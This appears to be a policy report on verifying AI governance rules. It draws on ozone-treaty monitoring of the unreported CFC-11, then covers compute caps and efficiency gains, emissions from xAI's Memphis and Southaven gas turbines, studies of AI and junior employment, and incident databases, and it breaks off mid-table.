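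High compliance may also reflect undemanding rules. In 1996 the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom questioned whether high compliance showed cooperation, since states easily keep treaties that require little of them. For example, every state would comply with a cap of 10³⁰ FLOP, because reaching it within a year would take about 80 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times as many as exist.

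A treaty can have a good record because the problem it addresses is easy to solve, as Mitchell (2006) points out in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*. Only a limited number of factories made ozone-damaging chemicals, whereas millions of people could smuggle endangered species. Mitchell also notes that states may ban a harmful activity if they have an affordable alternative, and otherwise only slow its growth. AI resembles the ozone problem in that few companies make the chips, but developers have no obvious substitute for a frontier model.

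### Four combinations

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, provides examples of three of the four ways compliance and harm can combine. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in fridges, aerosol sprays and foams. The chlorine in CFCs destroys the high-altitude ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation.

| | Harm falling | Harm rising |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept | China phases out CFC-12, and its emissions fall | Factories use more ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials, which the treaty allows |
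| Rule broken | Somebody secretly makes CFC-11, but the total chlorine in the air keeps falling | Iraq secretly enriches uranium before 1991 |

In *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the fall in China's emissions as evidence that the phase-out of CFC-12 succeeded.

The Montreal Protocol's exemption for raw materials shows how harm can grow while everyone keeps the rules. It covers ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators expected production to decline and only 0.5% to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study which found that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6% escapes. On those figures, emissions are about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed flat and the 0.5% estimate had been right. The study estimates that these emissions could delay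 the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Because the treaty exempts this use, a verifier who checked every factory against it would find no violation.

The table also depends on how one measures harm. The secret production raised emissions of CFC-11 itself, so on that narrower measure it belongs in the right-hand column with Iraq. AI rules have the same problem, because one rule may be meant to prevent cyberattacks and another to limit pollution or job losses. Unless a rule states which harm it should reduce and how to measure that harm, its supporters can later choose a measure that makes the rule look successful.

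### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their production of CFCs to the United Nations. By 2006 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero, and the treaty required all CFC production to stop by 2010. Emissions would continue for decades, because about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 remained in old products, mostly insulating foam, and was slowly leaking out. But with no new production, emissions should have fallen each year.

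In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues compared this expectation with air samples from remote sites around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4% a year in 2015–2017.

Scientists can turn such a slowdown into an estimate of emissions because they know roughly how fast the gas disappears:

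emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Natural processes remove about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). If the total falls by only 1%, new emissions must have replaced the other 1%. Using a more detailed model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

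The weather might have explained some of this. CFC-11 breaks down high in the atmosphere, so a change in the winds that carry it there could slow its decline without any new emissions. The researchers tested this in several ways:

- Most CFC-11 comes from the Northern Hemisphere. The gap in concentration between the hemispheres grew by 50%, as it would if northern emissions had risen. Other long-lived gases showed no change as large or as lasting.
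- At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. It had not done so before 2013.
- Computer simulations that used the real weather but held emissions constant could not reproduce the measurements.

The researchers concluded that emissions had risen, though the weather might account for up to half of the apparent increase. They thought it improbable that the gas was escaping faster from old foam, because the share leaking out each year would have had to double over 15 years. Unreported production was the most likely explanation.

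The measurements suggested a source in eastern Asia but could not locate it more precisely. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined readings from much closer stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, with models of how the wind carries pollution. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

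That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody had found the source of the rest two years later, when Montzka's team returned to the subject. University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that the study also could not identify the industry responsible, although journalists and an environmental group had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were using the gas. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* says the 2018 findings prompted investigations on the ground, and that the findings and investigations together led to a crackdown by the Chinese government.

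The crackdown seems to have worked. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in a year, to about 52,000, close to the level before the increase. The fall came before the pandemic slowed the economy, so they thought enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the cause. They also found that weather had exaggerated the original increase less than they had feared.

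Some of the damage is still to come. Foam traps most of the CFC-11 used to make it, so secret production was probably much larger than the emissions that revealed it. Montzka and colleagues estimate that by 2020 between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 had built up, mainly in foam, and that it will leak out over many years.

EFCTC, a European fluorocarbon industry body, argued in 2018 that the new emissions added only about 1% to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and would not significantly affect ozone recovery even if they continued. It has an interest in playing down the problem, but a short violation may do limited harm. Montzka and colleagues expect the secret production to add less than 2.5% to atmospheric chlorine, provided it has stopped. A violation that lasted for decades would have done much more harm.

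### What AI has instead of air samples

The scientists could catch the violation because CFC-11 is a single substance that mixes into air anyone can sample. They knew how fast it decays, and they had regular measurements going back to the 1970s from two independent networks. None of this required the factories to be honest or China to consent.

Only part of this applies to AI. Chips are partly traceable because they come from a few factories, but a chip is like the factory that makes CFC-11, not the gas itself. Air measurements in Hawaii can detect CFC-11, but they can't distinguish a secret training run from other uses of electricity.

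AI also has no equivalent of a known decay rate. CFC-11 disappears at a fairly steady pace, and a tonne of it contains as much chlorine as it did in 1990. A forbidden model lasts until every copy is deleted, and the same amount of compute can produce a more capable model each year. People can go on using a forbidden model after the chips that trained it have been switched off, so the danger can outlast the violation, as it can with the gas trapped in foam.

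The lack of a long baseline may be the easiest problem to fix. Counts of known data centres and incidents can't serve as a baseline yet, because they rise when people search harder. AI's closest equivalent to the station in Hawaii is a victim's own records, such as those Hugging Face kept of the July attack. If many companies recorded AI break-ins in the same way for ten years, researchers could begin to see trends that developers hadn't reported.

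Even the ozone monitoring networks have gaps. A scientist quoted by the University of Bristol (2021) said governments were taking steps to measure more regions, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows that they were still discussing better regional monitoring five years later.

### A fixed limit on compute gets weaker

Greene warned that concern for verifiability could lead governments to write less effective commitments. Compute limits carry this risk because compute is only a proxy for the dangerous capability governments want to limit.

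Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through better algorithms, data and training methods. Estimates of how fast this happens range widely. Suppose, as an illustration, that training efficiency triples every year and a treaty caps each run at 10²⁵ FLOP. After two years, a developer that stays exactly at the cap can train a model that would once have taken

10²⁵ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

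Every party has complied, every inspection has confirmed it, and the most capable lawful model is equivalent to one trained with nine times the original limit. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent of the cap after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
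| 10 times | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |

Sand lists this inflexibility among the causes of non-compliance, but here it weakens the treaty without anyone breaking it. The ozone treaty's exemption for raw materials failed similarly, because it relied on an estimate that stopped being true.

Lowering the cap as efficiency improves would address this, but a lower cap is harder to verify. To keep capability constant in the example, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the original cap but only about 32 to reach the new one. Governments would have to choose between a fixed cap that verifiers can enforce but that gradually stops working, and a falling cap that works only if verifiers can find ever smaller sites.

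Someone would also have to measure the efficiency gains. Developers have the best data, but they would have a reason to understate the gains if a high figure would tighten their limit. They may also want the details kept secret, as Anthropic did when METR analysed its progress. A treaty body would need confidential access to this information or would have to run its own tests. For example, it could train small models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same score, though the results may not hold for large models.

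Besides using better training methods, a developer can get around a cap on training compute by letting an existing model work longer on each question. This often produces better results, and the cap doesn't cover the extra compute it uses.

None of this makes a fixed limit useless. Without one, developers would probably have increased their compute too. If they had quadrupled it each year from the same starting point, the largest run after two years would have used 16 times as much compute, equivalent to

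16 × 9 × 10²⁵ = 1.44 × 10²⁷ FLOP

of training with the original methods. Capability still rises under the cap, but the largest run has only a sixteenth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. The true difference could be larger, because research into efficiency itself takes compute, or smaller, because a cap gives developers a stronger reason to pursue efficiency. Nor does a sixteenth of the compute mean a sixteenth of the danger, since nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

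### When a rule deserves the credit

A rule is effective if harm is lower than it would have been without the rule, whether the harm is rising or falling. The situation without the rule is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly.

The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of whether the Montreal Protocol is working, because it also depends on the weather. At its largest, the hole covered 8.83 million square miles in 2025, according to SciTechDaily's *This Year’s Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025). In 2026 it reached 10.5 million, the biggest in a decade, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Much of the change came from the polar vortex, the band of winds around Antarctica, which was weak in 2025 and unusually strong in 2026.

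Scientists separate the two causes by estimating how big each year's ozone hole would have been with the chlorine levels of around 2000. The 2025 hole would have been more than 1 million square miles bigger, and the 2026 hole 1 to 2 million square miles bigger. On this comparison, lower chlorine made the hole smaller in both years, and the small size of the 2025 hole was partly luck.

That still credits the lower chlorine rather than the treaty. To credit the treaty, researchers have to estimate how much of these chemicals the world would have emitted without it. CFCs also warm the climate, and according to an official assessment quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows Ozone Layer Recovery Effort 'Sets a Precedent'*, compliance avoids roughly 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the middle of the century. The assessment compares the real world with what it calls an "extreme scenario", in which these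 chemicals grow by 3% to 3.5% a year. Over 60 years, growth of 3% a year multiplies the total by almost six, while growth of 1% less than doubles it. The treaty surely deserves a lot of credit, but how much depends on the assumed growth rate. Some companies might have switched to other chemicals anyway, and Mitchell lists changes in prices and technology among the rival explanations researchers have to rule out.

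An AI rule could easily get credit it hasn't earned. Suppose a state requires annual audits, and break-ins by the audited developers' models fall from 40 a year to 25. Over the same period, break-ins by the models of developers outside the law fall from 40 to 28, because software companies have used AI to fix flaws in their products. The best estimate of the law's effect is then

(40 − 25) − (40 − 28) = 3 fewer break-ins

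and not 15. Even this assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and that the audits didn't simply change how many break-ins came to light.

A comparison group like this will be hard to find for frontier AI. There are only a few leading developers, they sell the same models almost everywhere, and a company that changes its procedures for Illinois will probably change them for California too. An international treaty that covered every developer would leave nobody to compare them with.

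Forecasts published in advance could be a partial substitute, as the CFC-11 case suggests. Scientists had projected how fast the gas should decline if production had stopped, so they could see that something was wrong when the measurements differed. Before an AI rule takes effect, governments could ask independent forecasters to publish how much harm they expect with the rule and without it. The forecasts might be poor, but nobody could adjust them afterwards to make the rule look good.

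## What do measurements of AI's environmental effects reveal?

Outsiders can measure part of AI's effect on the environment, because data centres use electricity and water, and some burn gas. However, an air sample can't reveal a forbidden training run the way it can reveal a banned refrigerant. Researchers and companies publish figures for the whole world, for a single chatbot question and for individual sites. The site figures are the most useful for checking whether a company kept a commitment.

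### The world's data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% from about 415 TWh in 2024. One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand.

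These totals come from a model, because nobody has meter readings for every data centre. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) explains that the agency starts with the stock of servers and other equipment, estimates how heavily operators use it, and adds the electricity for cooling. Much of the data comes from IDC, a market research firm.

To see how sensitive such a model is, imagine a million AI servers rated at 10 kilowatts each. They draw 60% of that on average, and their buildings need another 30% on top for cooling and other equipment. In a year they would use

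1,000,000 × 10 kW × 0.6 × 1.3 × 8,760 hours ≈ 68 TWh

If the servers averaged 50%, the figure would be 57 TWh. Few people outside the companies know the true percentage, and IEA's *Energy demand from AI* reports substantial uncertainty even about how much energy data centres use today.

AI's share is harder to estimate. The IEA reports separately on "AI-focused" data centres, whose consumption grew by 50% in 2025, but ordinary data centres can run AI models too. Total data-centre consumption grew by 17%, so AI-focused centres used at most about a third of the 2024 total (17 ÷ 50 = 34%), unless consumption by the others fell. If consumption by the others grew by 10%, the AI-focused share was about 18%.

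A global total is useful for planning power grids, but it can't show whether a particular company kept a promise. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically so that it can improve its projections.

### One prompt

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water. It estimated the prompt's emissions at 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (greenhouse gases converted to the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming).

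The energy figure depends on which equipment is counted. Google included the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling. Counting only the busy AI chips gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt, less than half as much. Neither count includes the energy used to train the model.

Google's figure is also a median, so half of all text prompts use more energy. The IEA says video generation, reasoning and work by agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. If 99 requests out of 100 used 0.24 watt-hours and the other used 1,000 times that, the average would be 2.6 watt-hours, 11 times the median.

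Efficiency per prompt is weak evidence of whether a company is keeping a pledge to cut total emissions. Google reports that emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold in a year. But if a company achieved that while its users sent 50 times as many prompts, its emissions from prompts would rise by about 14%.

### One site with two carbon totals

A company can also report two very different carbon figures for the same electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 1 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh. Its owner has bought certificates for 900,000 MWh from wind farms elsewhere.

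Location-based accounting applies the local grid's average emissions to everything the site used:

1,000,000 × 0.4 = 400,000 tonnes

Market-based accounting gives the owner credit for the wind power it paid for:

(1,000,000 − 900,000) × 0.4 = 40,000 tonnes

Both methods are legitimate, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard, asks companies to report both. If the owner had promised to keep the site below 100,000 tonnes, it would have succeeded by one method and badly failed by the other, so a pledge has to name its method in advance.

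Market-based accounting has the advantage of rewarding companies that pay for clean power. But if the wind farms would have been built and run the same way without a company's money, the certificates lower the company's reported emissions without reducing actual emissions. Google used market-based accounting for the electricity in its per-prompt figure. Generating 0.24 watt-hours on the grid in this example would emit about 0.1 grams by the location-based method, roughly three times Google's total.

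Certificates also do nothing for people who live next to a gas turbine.

### The turbines near Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), began building its Colossus 1 data centre in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. To get power quickly, it brought in gas turbines. These emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can harm people's lungs and help to form ozone and fine particles.

In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes xAI's turbines, released thermal images of the site. Running turbines give off hot exhaust, so an infrared camera can tell them from idle ones. According to Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, the images showed that xAI had been operating more than 30 turbines without permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI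 had up to 35 turbines there, removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

By then xAI was building a second, much larger data centre, Colossus 2, near the state line. Its turbines stand about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no air permit because they were "mobile" and "temporary", as each would stay on a trailer and run for less than a year.

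Outsiders had trouble keeping track of how many gas turbines xAI was using. xAI started with 18 in summer 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and said it was running 27 as of January 2026. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* found 59 by July, using emails obtained through a public records request. Two of these were at a different site, which Reuters could not locate. By August there were 69. The figure of 27 may well have been accurate in January, but it was badly out of date by July.

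The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed with Mississippi in January 2026, writing that exempting such machines "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Almost two weeks later, Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven and saw more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running. The images are good evidence that the turbines were on, but they can't show how much NOx the turbines emitted.

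### What the satellites measured

To measure that, two teams used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that observes nitrogen dioxide (NO₂, part of NOx) over the United States every daylight hour. Both found about 50% more NO₂ above the area around the turbines from April to July 2026 than in the same months before the turbines arrived. One team used 2025 as its baseline, and the other used the average of 2024 and 2025.

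The turbines almost certainly caused the increase in NO₂ at Southaven. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a second satellite to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations and found that its increase was the most unusual. The NO₂ grew as the turbines arrived, and it spread downwind and built up when the wind was weak. Two existing power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to account for the increase.

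The teams disagree about how much the turbines emit. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, worked backwards from the satellite images. They rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, averaged the images over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution that was there before the turbines. From the resulting plume and the wind speed they calculated an emission rate. They then tried the method on seven power plants that have instruments in their chimneys. It gave results that were too low by a factor of 1.78, so they corrected the Southaven estimate:

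489 × 1.78 ≈ 870 kg of NOx per hour

Qiang and colleagues used a list of the turbines, the hours they ran in June and the typical emissions of each model to calculate an emission rate of 216 kg per hour.

| Basis of the estimate | NOx, kg per hour |
|---|---|
| Limits in the permit for a permanent plant at the site | 47 |
| Qiang and colleagues' list of turbines, April to July 2026 | 216 |
| Their check against scheduled gas deliveries, mid-July to September | 181–309 |
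| The most the plant could emit, according to opponents suing xAI (more than 5,000 US tons a year) | about 520 |
| Gauld and colleagues' satellite estimate, after February 2026 | 870 ± 165 |

The satellite estimate looks too high. It exceeds the most that xAI's opponents say the plant could emit. Gauld and colleagues calculate that, to match the estimate, the turbines without modern pollution controls would have to emit 0.93 kg per MWh, even if they all ran at full power all the time. Qiang and colleagues' inventory lists about 0.46 kg per MWh for those turbines, and tests of two similar turbines elsewhere found less than 0.4 kg.

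The lower estimate is also uncertain. Gas deliveries can confirm roughly how much the turbines ran, but not how cleanly they burned the gas, and these turbines may be dirtier than the ones tested. Instruments in the exhaust would measure the emissions directly, but Mississippi doesn't require continuous NOx monitoring on the temporary turbines.

Even 216 kg per hour is more than four times the 47 kg in the permit. But the permit covers 41 permanent turbines that were still under construction, so this doesn't mean xAI broke it. The permanent turbines must have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a system that removes most of the NOx from the exhaust. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had SCR in July. In Qiang and colleagues' inventory, the turbines without it produced about 78% of the electricity and 98% of the NOx.

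Satellites also measure all the NO₂ throughout the lower atmosphere, whereas federal air standards apply to the air people breathe. About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase, and 76% of them are Black. The nearest official NO₂ monitors are 25 km and 28 km away, outside that area, so official readings can't establish whether the air there met the standard.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines' NOx emissions cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. The estimated death toll nearly doubles if they use a more recent study of how fine particles affect death rates. The estimate leaves out some harms, such as childhood asthma.

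### What regulators and courts decided

Mississippi approved the permanent plant in March 2026, three weeks after the only public hearing. Opponents appealed, arguing that the permit relied on faulty data that understated the pollution, according to Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. When construction fell behind, the state let xAI keep many of the temporary turbines longer. Most of those without SCR can now stay until some time between March and July 2027.

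The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue when governments don't enforce it. The US Department of Justice asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security", as Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports. Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case on 19 October but refused to dismiss it.

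On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's own request for dismissal and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, which seriously weakened xAI's defence. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the court had not yet decided whether to stop the turbines while the case continues. Mississippi maintains that the turbines comply with its rules, and Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that in August the company said it would replace them with the permitted plant.

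The judge's ruling depended on the legal meaning of "mobile", and a more accurate satellite estimate would not have changed it. Measurements could matter more if the court has to decide on remedies. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. From 1 August 2025 to the ruling, one violation a day would come to

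455 × $124,400 ≈ $57 million

xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven, so it might consider that a reasonable price for getting power early.

The "temporary" label also makes pollution controls look like a bad investment. Qiang and colleagues calculate that SCR on a new turbine prevents health damage worth about 18% of its cost in one year, but around 150% over 30 years. A regulator that considers only the turbine's time at one site would see no reason to require SCR, and the next regulator could reason the same way when the turbine moves.

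### What the EU makes developers document

The EU's AI Act requires much less than a pollution permit does. Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers give this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it. The annex doesn't require them to document water use, carbon emissions or local air pollution.

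The energy figure could still help a regulator check how much compute a developer used. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. If each used about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, the run would need roughly 7,000 MWh. A developer that declared 10²⁵ FLOP and 14,000 MWh would need to explain why it used twice as much energy as expected.

A provider that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the compute it used. The two figures would then agree even if the compute figure was wrong. The European Commission would learn more by asking for meter readings.

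### Can pollution give a hidden site away?

Qiang and colleagues also searched the US for unusual increases in NO₂ without giving their program any locations to check. For August and September 2026, Southaven ranked first out of more than 227,000 grid squares. A verifier could combine this kind of search with electricity records to look for data centres that a state or company hadn't declared.

It would find only very large and dirty ones. Qiang and colleagues put the smallest detectable source at Southaven at about 100 kg of NOx per hour. At their average of 0.46 kg per MWh for turbines without SCR, that corresponds to

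100 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 217 MW

which is enough for roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. With SCR, turbines emit about 0.04 kg per MWh, so a plant could reach 2,500 MW before it showed up. A data centre that took its power from the grid would produce no plume of its own at all.

The same limit makes satellites poor at confirming that a plant is clean. Once the permanent turbines at Southaven are running, they could emit twice what their permit allows, 94 kg per hour, and satellites would probably not detect it. The permit requires instruments in the exhaust, which would detect the excess.

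Measurements of chimney emissions can't show whether xAI's Colossus 2 site is training a new model or answering questions for users of the company's chatbot, Grok. Safety testing is even harder to detect. A week of tests on 1,000 chips would use about 168 MWh, or 0.1% of what a 1-gigawatt site uses in that time. If xAI skipped the tests, the drop would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in the site's power use.

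## What do measurements of AI's effects on society reveal?

Researchers look for AI's effects on society in payroll data, surveys and news reports. Employment is the most instructive case because several teams have studied whether AI is taking jobs from young workers, and their findings seem to conflict.

### The missing junior jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses anonymised records from ADP, an American payroll company whose client firms employ over 26 million people. The paper follows a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, using ratings made with GPT-4.

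Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their 2022 level instead of 89%, so they are short by

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% in July 2025. It opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Dismissals did not rise. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the study finds no general loss of jobs.

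Comparing the exposed jobs with the less exposed ones accounts for anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy, but not for anything other than AI that hit the exposed jobs harder.

Critics have proposed several such reasons. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed. Another explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. But their measure of sensitivity is based mostly on industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office work.

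Education makes a bigger difference. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 percentage points worse than the least exposed fifth. Allowing for each occupation's share of graduates halved the difference to 9 points. Something else may have hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at what people learn in college, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They say they have not shown that AI caused the decline.

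### Was it remote work?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) proposes remote work as a different explanation. Remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slows their learning, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. Remote work also spread through many of the same occupations as AI. The paper's rankings of occupations by exposure to each had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

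The researchers used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025 in the share of new hires going to junior workers. When they estimated both effects together, the remote work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

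An invented example shows how an apparent effect can disappear like this. Each cell gives the number of occupations and how much junior hiring changed in them.

| | Suits remote work | Doesn't suit remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 80 occupations, −10% | 20 occupations, no change |
| Not exposed to AI | 20 occupations, −10% | 80 occupations, no change |

Remote work accounts for the whole decline in junior hiring. Hiring falls by 8% on average in the occupations exposed to AI and by 2% in the others, which makes AI seem responsible for the 6-point gap, but within each column, exposure to AI makes no difference.

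The example also shows why the question is hard to settle. Only 40 of the 200 occupations help distinguish between the two explanations, and a few unusual ones among them could change the answer. In the real data, such occupations include bank tellers and receptionists, who are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, and lawyers and family therapists, who can easily work from home but aren't exposed to AI.

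Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that young workers did worse in exposed jobs even where remote work is impractical. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced the 18-point difference only to 15 points. They also applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the ADP records as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring. They conclude that the disagreement comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and job advertisements and define junior workers by role and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age.

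The timing gives some support to each side. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. In the ADP records, employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then declined relative to other jobs, returning roughly to its earlier position by November 2022. If this decline had only been the end of a boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

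Both explanations may be partly right. Deming thinks remote work prepared junior office jobs for AI by turning them into sets of routine tasks that a machine could read. If so, there may be no clear way to divide the decline between remote work and AI.

### Why graduate unemployment hasn't jumped

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, new graduates should be struggling to find work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for this in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. It covers 22- to 25-year-olds who have a bachelor's degree and have left education. It compares only June, July and August of each year, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer.

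The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, up from 6.3% in 2022 but down from 7.8% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Including them added almost two points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly. Recent graduates also did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

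This and the Stanford result can both be true because the two studies measure different things. In 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for about 57 of every 100 jobs held by young workers in the ADP sample. By June 2026, about six of those 57 jobs had disappeared, but less exposed occupations had added about four, so total employment of young workers fell by only 2%. A graduate who hoped to write software but now manages a shop is employed, so her case doesn't raise the unemployment rate.

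Fairlie and Wu may also have missed an effect of AI because they studied young graduates. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same survey and found that the decline in exposed occupations fell on young workers without a degree. One of Fairlie and Wu's comparisons, between graduates and non-graduates, would also miss an effect that was equal in both groups. If AI raised unemployment by one point in each, the difference between them would stay the same.

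A household survey is also too imprecise to reliably detect small changes in a group this narrow. If it reached 1,000 recent graduates each summer, their unemployment rate would have to change by about 2.3 points between two summers to be distinguishable from chance. A finding of "no significant rise" is therefore consistent with a modest rise. According to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), Fairlie and Wu themselves warn that the classes of 2027 and later could suffer more.

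The ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly for education, health and public administration, and part of that difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. So the decline in junior office jobs looks real, but 19% is probably too high for the whole economy, and nobody has yet shown how much of the decline AI caused.

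Outsiders can't fully check the Stanford result either. Anyone can download the team's monthly figures for each occupation, but ADP's payroll records are confidential. ADP also supports the Stanford laboratory behind the study and can review the paper to keep confidential information out of it.

### Counting AI incidents

Nobody regularly counts the harm done by AI systems in the way that organisations count employment every month. Researchers instead use incident databases, in which most entries begin with news reports.

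The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors decide whether an event qualifies and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents and hazards. Software can process far more articles than human editors can, but it applies a definition with less judgement. Neither method will find an event that never reached the press. An attack by 700 agents may also be counted as one incident, the same as bad legal advice from a single chatbot.

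The number of entries can therefore rise because AI does more harm, because people use it more, or because journalists pay more attention. Here is an invented case in which all three numbers change:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI systems carry out | 100 million | 400 million |
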